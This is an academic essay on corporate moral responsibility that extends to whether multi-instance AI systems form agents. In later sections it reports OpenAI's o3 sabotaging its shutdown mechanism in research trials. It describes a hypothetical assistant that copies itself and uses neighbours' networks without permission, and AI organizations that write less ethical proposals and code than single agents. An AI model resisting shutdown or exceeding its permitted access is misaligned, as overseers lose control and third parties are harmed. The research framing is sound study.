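On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British car ferry bound for Dover, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer who should have made sure they were closed had left for the bridge. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise.

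The official inquiry blamed all three men, but it also blamed the operating company, Townsend Thoresen. The company's ships had put to sea with their doors open at least five times before. Captains had asked for a warning light on the bridge, but managers refused, and one asked whether the captains also needed a light to tell them the crewman was awake and sober. The inquiry found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

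Prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. In 1990 the judge accepted that a company could commit the crime, but English law at the time required a guilty individual senior enough to count as the company's controlling mind. The prosecution could not show that there was one, so the judge directed the jury to acquit the company. Pettit concludes that we should hold the company responsible as well as the individuals, because if we hold only individuals responsible, the blame we can assign may fall well short of the harm.

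List warns against moving too quickly from the shortfall to the company's guilt. Suppose an unforeseeable surge of pedestrians causes a deadly stampede, and nobody has done anything wrong. The crowd does not become a responsible agent just because there is no one else to blame. A company, too, is responsible only if it meets the three conditions itself.

The ferry company seems to meet two of the conditions fairly easily. It had access to the relevant information, since it had records of earlier sailings with open doors and its captains had written to its managers. It also had control, because it fitted warning lights to the sister ships within days of the disaster and could have done so earlier. Moral agency is less certain. The company had people who ruled on safety requests, but its procedures may have been so poor that it had no working way to judge whether a refusal was wrong. List's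 answer is that governments should license powerful organizations only if they can show that they meet the conditions, so a company that fell short should not have been running ferries.

List agrees that individuals can share the responsibility. They may have carried out the group's decisions, authorized them, or designed the organization that made them, and they are responsible for what they did knowingly and voluntarily in those roles. He denies only that their shares must add up to the whole. Critics can reply that in this case the law created much of the gap. The court would not combine several people's failings into one crime, but we can still morally blame each of half a dozen managers a good deal. In 2007 Parliament removed the legal obstacle by passing an act that lets juries convict a company of manslaughter because of how its senior managers organized its activities.

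Even if the company was responsible, "betrayal" is probably the wrong word for what it did. It failed its passengers terribly, but through carelessness, which alone is not disloyalty. The conditions are relevant to betrayal because they help establish that a failure was the company's own act.

### The objection from feeling

The philosophers Matthew Baddorf, Amy Sepinwall and David Shoemaker think that the three conditions leave out something essential to blame. Bennett reports an argument that one can set out as follows:

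1. To hold a party morally responsible for a wrong is to treat it as a fitting target of resentment and other reactive attitudes.
2. These attitudes seek an acknowledgement from the wrongdoer that it did wrong.
3. A proper acknowledgement has to be felt. The wrongdoer must empathize with the victim and feel some of the pain it caused.
4. Companies cannot feel anything.
5. So companies are not fitting targets of these attitudes, and they are not morally responsible.

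The argument depends mostly on its third premise, for which its defenders give two reasons. Baddorf thinks that resentment is satisfied only when the wrongdoer gains an "experiential understanding" of what it did, which someone who merely knows the facts does not have. Shoemaker's reason is that resentful people want the wrongdoer's own suffering to move it to make amends.

If the argument works, being furious with BP over an oil spill is more like being furious with a broken machine, and Cogley's account of betrayal would not apply to companies. To rule out betrayal on Stout's account as well, the argument needs the further premise that only a morally responsible party can betray. That premise is plausible, and it would explain why Fletcher's dog hasn't betrayed its owner by taking the burglar's steak.

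But a man incapable of remorse or empathy might promise to keep a friend's secret, understand perfectly well what loyalty requires, and sell the secret to a newspaper. Most people would say that he has betrayed his friend. If he is morally responsible, then responsibility doesn't require the capacity for a felt acknowledgement, and the third premise is false. If he isn't, then a party can betray someone without being responsible in this demanding sense. The example is limited, however, because the man still enjoys the money, whereas a company is supposed to have no feelings at all.

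### Whether a company feels anything

*What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2018) defends the fourth premise but rejects the conclusion. It relies on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of information, which a system has only if its parts are physically integrated. A mathematical measure called phi expresses how much of this information a system has. Roughly, phi is high when the parts affect one another so much that dividing the system would destroy much of what it does as a whole.

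The human cortex has dense feedback connections that carry a great deal of information very quickly, while a company's employees exchange far less through emails and meetings. List tentatively concludes that companies lack the kind of integration that consciousness seems to depend on. Integrated information theory also implies that where conscious systems would overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious. Each employee's brain is far more integrated than the company, so the company itself would not be conscious even if its phi were above zero.

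On List's view, group agents can nonetheless have beliefs and goals, because agency depends on what a system does and can exist in brains, computers or organizations. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends instead on the physical structure that carries out those functions. Someone who accepts both claims has a principled reason to think that a company can have agency without consciousness.

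Not everyone accepts them. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if consciousness is a purely material phenomenon, the United States is probably conscious, since it processes information and responds to its surroundings in many of the ways that lead materialists to credit animals with consciousness. *What it might be like to be a group agent* calls List's rejection too quick, because groups could in principle integrate information closely enough, though their experiences would probably be very unlike their members'. List himself grants that a group might be a candidate for consciousness in a far-fetched case imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, in which the population of China acts out a brain, with each person playing one neuron. Integrated information theory is also highly controversial, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. But List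 thinks that the rival theory that ties consciousness to synchronized firing of neurons would lead to the same verdict on companies, so his conclusion doesn't depend on integrated information theory alone.

List draws a different moral conclusion from companies' lack of consciousness than Baddorf and the others do. He asks what makes something matter for its own sake. Being human is too narrow a test because it excludes animals. Having goals is too broad because it includes BP and self-driving cars, and moral agency includes some companies but excludes great apes. He concludes that consciousness, or the potential for it, is necessary. A company therefore has no rights that rest on its own moral importance. It can own property, sign contracts and sue, but only because those rights serve people's interests.

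On List's view, a company can have duties without mattering for its own sake. A baby is roughly the opposite, since it matters for its own sake but cannot yet have duties. List's view also fits Stout's remark that someone who betrays a party betrays its members. A company might betray its customers, but someone who betrayed the company would wrong the people in it.

### A bank that is sorry

In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reject the third premise. They argue that a company can have a functional equivalent of guilt, meaning a state that does in the company what guilt does in a person. People who feel guilt recognize that they have done wrong and that their victims have a legitimate complaint. They are disposed to admit the wrong and make up for it, even when that requires sacrifice, and they become less likely to repeat it. A company could have a state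 with these effects without anything feeling pain.

In September 2016, days after the authorities announced $185 million in penalties against Wells Fargo, the bank said it would drop its sales targets for branch staff, and its chief executive, John Stumpf, told a Senate committee that he was deeply sorry. Stumpf may well have felt sorry, but the feeling would have been his, not the bank's. If the bank had a functional equivalent of guilt, the evidence would be in its decisions.

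Those decisions are hard to interpret. The Los Angeles Times had reported on the unauthorized accounts in 2013, and the bank kept its sales targets for almost three more years. It acted only after it was publicly punished, so a functional equivalent of fear would explain the change at least as well as a functional equivalent of guilt. In 2017 the bank extended its search for unauthorized accounts and raised its estimate from about 2.1 million to about 3.5 million. This looks more like making amends, although the bank was also facing customer lawsuits and political scrutiny.

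Better evidence would be a decision that fear could not explain. Suppose the bank found more wronged customers whom nobody else knew about, told them and paid them back. Suppose also that a new manager later proposed similar targets and the board refused, citing what the bank had done to its customers before. The company would then be acting on its recognition of the wrong, at some cost and without outside scrutiny. That would answer Shoemaker's worry about motivation fairly well, because something other than suffering would be moving the company to make amends.

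Baddorf's worry about understanding is harder to answer. A ferry company can't know what it is like to lose a child at sea, however many reports it commissions. Its employees may know, or may come close after meeting the families, but on List's view none of them is the company. How much this matters probably depends on the wrong done. Someone who paid fees on an account she never opened mainly wants the bank to admit what it did, return the money and stop. A bereaved father may want someone to understand what he has lost, and a company can offer that only by sending a person.

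### What people think about corporate minds

Defenders of the objection from feeling appeal to what resentment seeks, so how people actually respond to companies is relevant. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about an invented company, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sentences about what Acme believed, wanted, intended, knew or had decided all averaged above 5. Sentences about what it was experiencing or feeling, such as excruciating pain or great joy, each averaged below 5, most of them well below. In a further study, the sentence that Acme regretted its recent decision averaged about 6, but the sentence that it was feeling regret averaged below 3.

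Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily ascribe thoughts to groups but not conscious experiences. But Adam Arico found in 2010 that people accepted sentences about a group's feelings more readily when these included some context, as "regretting a recent decision" does and "feeling regret" does not. In the same year, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found that people in Hong Kong were more willing than Americans to ascribe experiences to groups. Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols reported in 2013 that people who ascribe a mental state to a group often mean that its members have it, which weakens the ratings as evidence that ordinary people believe in group minds.

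Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier (2015) studied how such beliefs affect moral reactions. Their participants thought companies could have intentions but could not feel pain. Companies that did wrong still provoked anger, but companies that suffered wrong received less sympathy than individual people did. This pattern closely resembles List's view that companies can have duties without mattering for their own sake.

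It also counts somewhat against the objection from feeling. If people are angry with companies while believing that companies feel nothing, their anger apparently doesn't depend on expecting a felt acknowledgement. However, a study by Simone Tang and Kurt Gray (2018) supports the objection. They found that people attributed more feeling to an organization when its chief executive represented it, and that this made punishing the organization more satisfying and its apologies more effective. People may be able to blame something that can't feel and still find its remorse unsatisfying.

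Experiments like these can show where philosophers misdescribe what people mean by blame or betrayal. They cannot settle whether companies feel anything, since most participants have never had a reason to think about it. Like the surveys about banks, they also cannot settle whether anger at a company is fitting, which Hawley denied.

### Borrowed reasons

Other critics leave feelings aside and argue that a company has no moral capacities of its own. On Pettit's account, a moral agent is conversable, which means that others can challenge it with reasons and it can answer with reasons. A customer can write to a bank to say that a charge is unfair, and the bank can explain the charge or withdraw it. But a person reads the letter, sees that the complaint is just, and persuades a committee of other people. The bank seems to respond to reasons only because its staff do.

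List replies that it doesn't matter how a company achieves conversability as long as the company as a whole has it. By analogy, he says, we attribute a person's actions to the person and not to her cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, and we would still do so even if a device that was itself an agent took over the cerebellum's work.

The telephone comparison is too simple because a company can respond differently from its members. Every employee who sees a complaint may agree with it, but company procedures may prevent any of them from acting on it. The firm with the faulty product may also warn its customers even if most of its directors doubt that it has to.

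Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019) deny that either robots or collectives are morally responsible. Their argument about robots concerns control and draws on Alfred Mele's account of autonomy, in which an agent's history matters as well as its present abilities. If others have engineered an agent's values in a way that bypassed its capacity to assess them, it is not responsible for acting on those values. The corresponding worry about companies is that founders and owners install a company's goals, so whatever it does expresses their choices.

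A shell company that exists only to hold its parent company's debts has no aims it could revise, so blaming it instead of its owners would be a mistake. A bank that has changed its directors, business and rules many times, partly in response to criticism, is different. Its founders influenced it, but parents also influence a child's values, and we still hold the grown child responsible. Unlike parents, directors never stop shaping the company, so the comparison is imperfect. But when directors change the company's goals through its own procedures, the company is arguably revising them itself.

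List's reply leaves one difficulty. Every conversable company has conscious members, and at some point at least one of them has to see that a complaint is just or that a promise is binding. Although companies are good evidence that a responsible agent doesn't need a single consciousness of its own, they don't show that it could do without conscious parts, because nobody has ever run a company without people.

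## What the agent could be in a multi-instance AI system

To decide whether a company is an agent, we can start with its members, who are listed on its payroll. There is no comparable list for an AI system made of many running copies. Philosophers disagree about what its members would be, and on some views a thousand copies are a single thing, not a group.

### One assistant, many customers

Suppose a bank offers an AI assistant in its phone app, and at noon on Monday ten thousand customers are using it. The assistant runs on a model that a developer trained and licensed to the bank. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a design for the calculation that uses them. The weights stay the same while customers use the assistant. The developer keeps copies of them on computers in several data centres, and each computer handles many conversations at once.

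The model writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the weights and on everything already in the conversation. Ms Ahmed is asking about a fee and Mr Brown about a mortgage. Their answers come from the same weights, but nothing Ahmed writes affects what Brown reads, because each is talking to a separate instance. A thread is a whole conversation, whichever models contribute to it. If the app sends Ahmed's easy questions to a small model and a hard one to a larger model, her one thread contains two instances.

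The assistant also has a persona, the character it presents to customers. The persona comes partly from training and partly from the bank, which starts every conversation with hidden instructions that give the assistant a name and tell it to be cautious about investments. Finally, software around the model adds these instructions, looks up Ahmed's account, stores notes for her next visit and pays a refund when the model's output calls for one. Without this software, the model could only produce text.

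If the assistant tells Ahmed something false about her fee, she may say that "it" misled her, and "it" could refer to any of these things.

### The candidates

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates and the standards philosophers have used to choose between them. David Chalmers looks for whatever we are talking to when we talk to a chatbot. He thinks it should process what we write and produce the replies, last through the conversation, have apparent beliefs and desires that fit together, really have roughly those beliefs and desires, and form a single system. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use a test much like Dennett's. They look for an entity whose behaviour we can predict well by crediting it with a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing things more finely than necessary.

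The case for the model is that all the instances share it. The developer trains, tests and names the model, and if ten thousand instances share a bad habit, the cause is probably in the weights. But Chalmers rejects the model as the agent for three reasons. It is an abstract object, like a symphony, and could exist without anyone running it. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas whatever Ahmed is talking to seems to learn about her fee. And it behaves so differently in different settings that no single description of its character fits. Goldstein and Lederman agree that we cannot predict a model's behaviour well enough by crediting it with beliefs and desires.

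A physical run, meaning a particular computer running the model for a period of time, is at least a concrete thing. But developers don't give each conversation its own computer. Ahmed's first answer may come from a machine in New York, her second from Texas and her third from California, so if the physical run were the agent, she would have talked to three agents. Meanwhile the machine in New York may also be working on Brown's mortgage, so its behaviour may be no more consistent than the model's.

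The instance fits Ahmed's experience better. It includes the processing behind her answers, whichever machines do the work, and excludes Brown's mortgage. Jonathan Birch objects that an instance only seems to be a lasting conversation partner. The model does a separate calculation for each token, and in his view only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one calculation with the next. He thinks this is far too little to make them parts of one mind.

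Beckmann and Butlin reply that the passes have much richer connections. When a language model processes a token, it stores signals about that token at every layer, and later passes retrieve the relevant ones. After reading "Michael Jordan", the model has combined the two names and linked them to basketball, so a later pass can use the result. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 such connections feeding into the pass for the 101st token in Meta's Llama 3 70B. Birch could answer that these signals contain nothing new, because a computer with the same weights could recalculate them all from the transcript. That is true, but Beckmann and Butlin's point is about how later passes actually use earlier ones.

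Chalmers prefers the thread because otherwise Ahmed's conversation partner would be replaced when the app switches models mid-conversation, perhaps without her noticing. But one agent can then be spread over several models, which may have different dispositions. Beckmann and Butlin think the connections between passes count against the thread, because a new model can't use the old one's stored signals and has to work through the transcript afresh. They therefore prefer the instance, even though this means one conversation can involve two minds.

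Personas are a further complication because the right prompts can radically change how an instance behaves mid-conversation. Researchers have found patterns inside models that correspond to character traits. As Loi (2026) explains in *This Is So Claude!*, they compare a model's internal activity when it shows a trait, such as flattering users, with its activity when it doesn't. The difference is a direction, called a persona vector, which they can use to predict the trait and to strengthen or weaken it. Beckmann and Butlin draw on this work to propose two further candidates for what the agent is. One is the stretch of a single instance during which it keeps the same persona. The other is all the stretches with the same persona in every instance of a model, so that Ahmed and Brown would be talking to the same agent after all. Both proposals require personas to have fairly clear and stable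 boundaries inside the model, and the evidence for this is preliminary.

The proposal that joins Ahmed's and Brown's conversations is the most favourable to a verdict on a whole fleet, since it would make the fleet one agent even if its instances never communicated. Loi's argument is a reason for caution. He begins with people who judge an unfamiliar text to be "so Claude", meaning typical of Anthropic's model. If they can do this reliably, which nobody has yet tested properly, they are probably recognizing a real character. But that isn't the same as recognizing an individual. An unfamiliar guitar solo may sound typical of David Gilmour although an imitator played it. Similarly, a human parodist can write like Claude, and Claude can follow instructions to write quite differently.

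Some philosophers would reject all the candidates for the agent. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes the enactivist view, on which an agent must set its own boundaries rather than have an observer draw them. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude on such grounds that current language models are not agents. The dispute about where to draw the boundaries of a multi-instance system seems to support them. But enactivists base agency on how living things are organized, so companies would probably fail their test too. If so, anyone who accepts that a company can be an agent has already rejected the test.

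The instance is the most useful candidate for the agent when comparing multi-instance AI systems with companies. Instances can receive different information, disagree and outvote one another, as company directors can. If the agent is instead the model, its copies together are one agent, and a theory of groups has nothing to explain.

### Counting agents by their goals

Lawyers also need to count AI agents, to know which one caused a harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone in 2030 who lets an assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using the networks of neighbours, including a defence contractor. The small agents no longer exist, and it is hard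 even to say how many AI agents were involved.

Arbel and colleagues propose identifying AI agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. A collection of running programs counts as one agent if it behaves as though it were rationally pursuing one set of goals, whether or not it is conscious and whichever companies built its parts. They illustrate why this matters with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either does wrong. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to treat them as one.

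This is a sensible rule for deterring people, but it can give odd results about who did what. Suppose Anna alone promised to keep a friend's secret, and Betty sold it to a newspaper without telling Anna. The twins' happiness with each other's success would be a good reason to fine them both, but it would not obviously show that Anna had broken her promise.

Copying makes the test difficult to apply. A developer can copy a model's weights alone, the weights and the instructions, or a whole conversation so far. Suppose the bank copies Ahmed's whole conversation, then has one copy deal with her fee and the other investigate fraud. At the moment of copying, the two have the same apparent beliefs and goals. An hour later they have different information and tasks. Neither has a better claim to be the original, and the test doesn't specify how far they must diverge before they count as two. Arbel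 and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, and also point out that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

The answer depends partly on whether an agent's goals refer to itself. A woman who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when her friend climbs it. If an instance's goal is that Ahmed should get help, a copy can achieve it. If its goal is to be the one who helps Ahmed, a copy can't. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by the AI safety group Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-interested concern to their copies. This evidence is weak, because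 the words "never run again" also made shutdown sound more serious.

Their liability proposal avoids settling such questions. The law would create algorithmic corporations, or A-corps, that could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits. Identifiable humans would own each A-corp, but AI systems would run it. The owners would give an AI manager a secure digital key, and the manager could issue other instances with limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100. The law would attribute everything those instances did with their permissions to the A-corp, so a victim could sue it without identifying which instance did the harm. The owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, but courts could make them pay more in some cases, such as fraud.

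Arbel and colleagues also predict that A-corps would become coherent agents. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so managers would give important permissions only to instances that shared their goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of resources. The survivors would pursue fairly consistent goals, and the threat of damages would deter them. This prediction is less secure than the proposal because it assumes that AI managers can tell which instances share their goals, which human researchers find hard. But Townsend's suggestion that outsiders help make a group an agent by holding it to account gives the prediction some support.

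### Four ways to arrange the instances

List's conditions require an agent to have beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on both. Whether the bank's instances jointly meet these conditions depends on how the bank connects them.

In the app as described so far, the instances never communicate. Ahmed's instance may meet the conditions by itself, since it represents her fee, aims to answer her question and can get the software to pay a refund, but the ten thousand instances together do not. If Ahmed's instance works out that the bank's fee rule is unlawful, Brown's will go on applying it. If one instance grants a refund and another refuses it in identical circumstances, nothing in the app detects the contradiction.

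They may still behave so similarly that an observer can predict what nearly all of them will do. But if a factory builds ten thousand alarm clocks to the same faulty design, they will all run slow, and nobody would say that they share a goal of making people late. The common cause explains the agreement. In a single agent, something also maintains the agreement, so that when one belief changes, other beliefs that depended on it tend to change too. Correcting Ahmed's instance corrects none of the other copies. Identical copies that agree are therefore not one agent just because they agree. (The bank is a group agent if List is right, and it may be acting through all of them.)

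Now suppose that the bank gives each disputed fee to three instances, which vote. They must decide whether the bank made an error in charging the fee (p), whether its policy refunds such errors (q), and whether the customer should get a refund (r), which is true exactly when p and q are both true. Three copies with the same information would usually agree. But the software usually adds some randomness to a model's choice of tokens, and the copies may also have read different documents:

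| Instance | p: bank made an error | q: policy refunds such errors | r: refund due |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which read the complete file | yes | yes | yes |
| B, which read an old version of the policy | yes | no | no |
| C, which read an incomplete bank statement | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The system would record that the bank had made the kind of error it refunds, and then refuse the refund. This is the directors' dilemma, arising without any people. The bank's programmers could remove it by building the premise-based procedure into the software. The three instances and the software would then together have a consistent view of Ahmed's case that two of the three instances reject.

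This gives the voting system rational unity about a single case. Another three instances will handle the next customer, and they may decide that the policy doesn't allow refunds for such errors. Directors would probably remember what they decided last week, or an angry customer would remind them. The voting system has no lasting view of the policy unless the software records past decisions and makes later instances either follow them or openly overturn them.

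The votes of copies are also weaker evidence than the votes of different people. If three directors each have a 0.6 chance of being right about p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority has a 0.648 chance of being right. If three copies are each as reliable as a director but always make the same mistakes, the majority has only a 0.6 chance of being right.

The bank might instead have a lead instance direct the others. If asked to review all of last year's complaints about fees, the lead instance would divide them into batches, start forty more instances to read them and combine their findings. Such systems already exist. Arbel and colleagues quote the developer of Kimi K2.5, who claims the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents. The lead instance's plan gives the system a common goal, and its notes give it a common set of beliefs, so rational unity is easier to achieve this way than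 by voting.

But the unity may belong only to the lead instance, as it may belong only to a boss who runs a firm as a dictator. The agent may then be the lead instance, with the forty others as its instruments. Fourie describes the philosopher Peter French's view that a company's intentions come from its internal decision structure, meaning its organizational chart and its rules for making decisions. An AI system could have a similar structure, for example if the lead instance needed a second instance's agreement to approve a large refund. One test would be to replace the lead instance halfway through the work. If the new lead picked up the written plan and continued, the plan would belong to the system more than to either lead. If it started again with a different aim, the system would have had no lasting aim of its own.

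Finally, many instances could share messages and a memory with none of them in charge. If one discovers that the fee rule is unlawful and writes this in the shared memory, the others may read it and stop applying the rule. Unlike with the separate copies, a correction to one instance then reaches the rest. The memory can also remain after an instance finishes its work, much as a company outlasts its employees.

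Shared memory makes rational unity possible but does not guarantee it. One instance may write that a rule is unlawful and another that the legal department has approved it, and other instances may act on either note. A company's employees can also contradict one another by email for months, but someone in the company usually has the authority to settle the dispute. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face case coordinated through a message board, which makes them at least comparable to List's strikers. They would be more than that only if a shared plan or a way of settling disagreements governed what they did together.

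### Testing for a collective agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a way to make such judgements precise. Roughly, they count a group as one agent if treating it as a single rational agent correctly predicts its behaviour, including when someone changes its circumstances. The method has four steps:

1. Describe the group as a causal game. This is a diagram of the players' decisions, the chance events and the payoffs, with arrows that show what affects what. It also includes the rule behind each item, such as a player's policy for choosing.
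2. Identify the agents. A player is an agent with a certain goal if, whatever the other rules are, it chooses the policy that best serves that goal. Anything at all would pass this test if its "goal" were one that every outcome satisfied equally, so a genuine agent must also change its behaviour in response to some change in the other rules.
3. Construct a simpler game in which one agent replaces several, and a translation from the detailed game to the simpler one. The translation covers both outcomes and interventions, meaning changes that someone makes from outside.
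4. Compare two routes. Intervene in the detailed game and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and see what happens in the simpler game. If the two routes always match, the simpler game is a faithful description, and the group behaves as one agent.

Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is a common type of learning system made up of a critic and an actor. The critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Suppose action 1 leads to a good state with probability 0.2 and action 2 with probability 0.7, and the chance of a reward is 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. The critic predicts 0.26 for action 1 and 0.66 for action 2, so the actor chooses action 2. Swapping the two reward probabilities changes the predictions to 0.74 and 0.34, so the actor switches to action 1. A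 single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices. They prove that this match holds generally in their model. The system as a whole therefore pursues a goal that neither part has, much as a firm can hold a view that all its directors reject.

They also prove that a group cannot be a higher-level agent if each part's policy stays the same whatever happens to the other rules, provided the simpler game doesn't merge things that the parts can tell apart. This is why the alarm clocks don't form an agent.

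Another of their examples shows that a shared goal isn't enough to make two players one agent. Each player chooses 0 or 1. If both choose 0 they receive 1 point, if both choose 1 they receive 2 points, and if they differ they receive nothing. Both want to maximize their joint score. But if each only responds to what the other is doing, they can get stuck choosing 0, because a player who switched alone would reduce the score to nothing. A single agent in control of both choices would never stay there. The pair therefore fails the test, although it passes if each player chooses on the correct assumption that the other will adapt. By contrast, Arbel and colleagues' test seems to count any two players with the same goal as one agent. Copies of an AI model may likewise share a goal but have no way to switch together.

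### How far a country is an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured degrees of collective agency. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. Each citizen benefited from her own country's pollution up to a point and suffered from the world's total. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in the goals of five imaginary agents, one per country. They tested how well this five-agent model predicted the new pollution levels under three voting rules.

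Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make it best for them to report honestly, and the country chooses the level that maximizes its citizens' total benefit. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides for the country. The baseline for comparison is the error from guessing that pollution would stay at its original level, or at its original average level under the random dictator rule.

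| Voting rule | Error when assuming no change | Error when treating countries as agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The model worked well for the two rules that combine everyone's votes. Under the random dictator rule, it did worse than assuming no change, even though a single person with perfectly consistent wishes then runs each country. This is probably because each new draw of the lottery picks a person with different wishes, and the preferences of a thousand citizens do not show which citizen's wishes will count. An AI system that started a lead instance with different instructions every morning would pose the same problem.

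The figures depend on how well one prediction method worked, so they are not a pure measure of agency. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, a country is exactly equivalent to a single agent, so the remaining error of 0.062 comes from the estimation. The failure under the random dictator rule might also be partly due to the network. The citizens voted on only one number, so the discursive dilemma could not arise, and the good result for median voting does not show that a majority of AI instances would stay consistent when voting on connected questions such as p, q and r. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss how to apply the method to groups of language models, but they have not done so.

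### What behaviour leaves out

Even if the two games matched perfectly, the group's goal would remain uncertain because, as Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge, observers generally cannot infer an agent's goal from behaviour alone. If the bank's system refuses most refunds, it may be trying to save money or to apply a strict policy correctly. Experiments that change one thing at a time can rule out some explanations, but only for the situations they cover. This uncertainty matters much more to someone who judges alignment by motives than to someone who judges it by behaviour. The games also describe a group whose members have settled into stable policies, so they are less suited to instances that are still adapting to one another.

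A test of this kind can also count too many things as agents. Suppose that an employee secretly writes every message the bank's instances send one another. The instances may behave like a single agent with one goal, but the goal is the employee's. An investigator would discover this only by including the employee in the diagram. Jørgensen and colleagues themselves suggest that people might intuitively see collective agency in a school of fish avoiding a predator, or in a market of buyers and sellers, though neither can make a promise.

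By Stout's definition, betrayal requires a commitment to be loyal. A country that adjusts its pollution predictably behaves as though it had goals, but this doesn't show that it can recognize a promise as binding or answer an accusation of breaking one. The same is true of the bank's system. To find out whether the system treated a commitment to Ahmed as a reason to act, an investigator would need to read both the list of refunds and what the instances wrote to one another before they refused her.

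## When a group of AI agents behaves worse than its members

In recent experiments, groups of AI instances sometimes did things that a single instance of the same model rarely did. A bank checking its AI assistant would probably test one instance at a time. If that instance treated customers fairly in a thousand trial conversations, this would not guarantee that forty instances working together would be at least as fair, even though they could catch one another's mistakes.

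A group of AI agents might behave worse than its members for several reasons. The group might be an agent with a goal of its own, as List and Pettit think some firms are. Its members might have coordinated badly, so that the group missed a concern each of them would have had alone. Or small tendencies in the members might have built up through repeated contact into an outcome that nobody aimed at (statistical drift). Someone who judges alignment by behaviour might call the group misaligned in all of these cases, but someone who judges by motives needs to know whether the group had motives at all.

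### Consultants and programmers

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared "AI organizations" with single agents on the same 12 tasks. In these organizations, instances of one model take different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, where most of the researchers work.

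In ten of the tasks, the AI system had to write a consulting proposal for a client that wanted, for example, to grow or cut costs. The researchers based each task on a case in which an American federal agency had acted against a company. One task, about a regional bank that wanted a larger market share and higher margins, was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which faced a $355 million settlement over discriminatory lending. The organizations had managers, specialists and "interns" that searched the web, and their members emailed one another. The single agent received a list of the same roles and was told to imagine the consultants' deliberations before writing. AI graders then scored each proposal for business value and for ethics, measured by how well it fitted principles adapted from Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave.

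The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would get as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more. The other had to select which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. A manager agent divided the work among coding agents, which had to approve one another's code. The researchers ran the finished programs and counted the views, the false stories, the costs and the missed cases of sepsis.

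All scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows the organizations' average score minus the single agents' average, for Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News articles | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

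With Opus 4.1, the organizations did better for the client and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. Part of the difference in consulting arose because single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the ethics gap fell only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original scale of 1 to 7. To check whether the AI grader was merely rewarding cautious wording, the researchers had human raters judge 74 proposals by what would happen if the client carried them out. The raters gave the single agents 0.72 on average and the organizations 0.38, a smaller gap than the AI grader's on the same proposals (0.85 against 0.42) but still a large one.

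Shen and colleagues looked for the causes in the agents' messages and found that one was the division of work. Consultant agents that could see the whole project raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did their part without considering ethics. Single agents saw the whole problem and always reasoned explicitly about ethics. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined the model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 organizations relied on the predictions alone.

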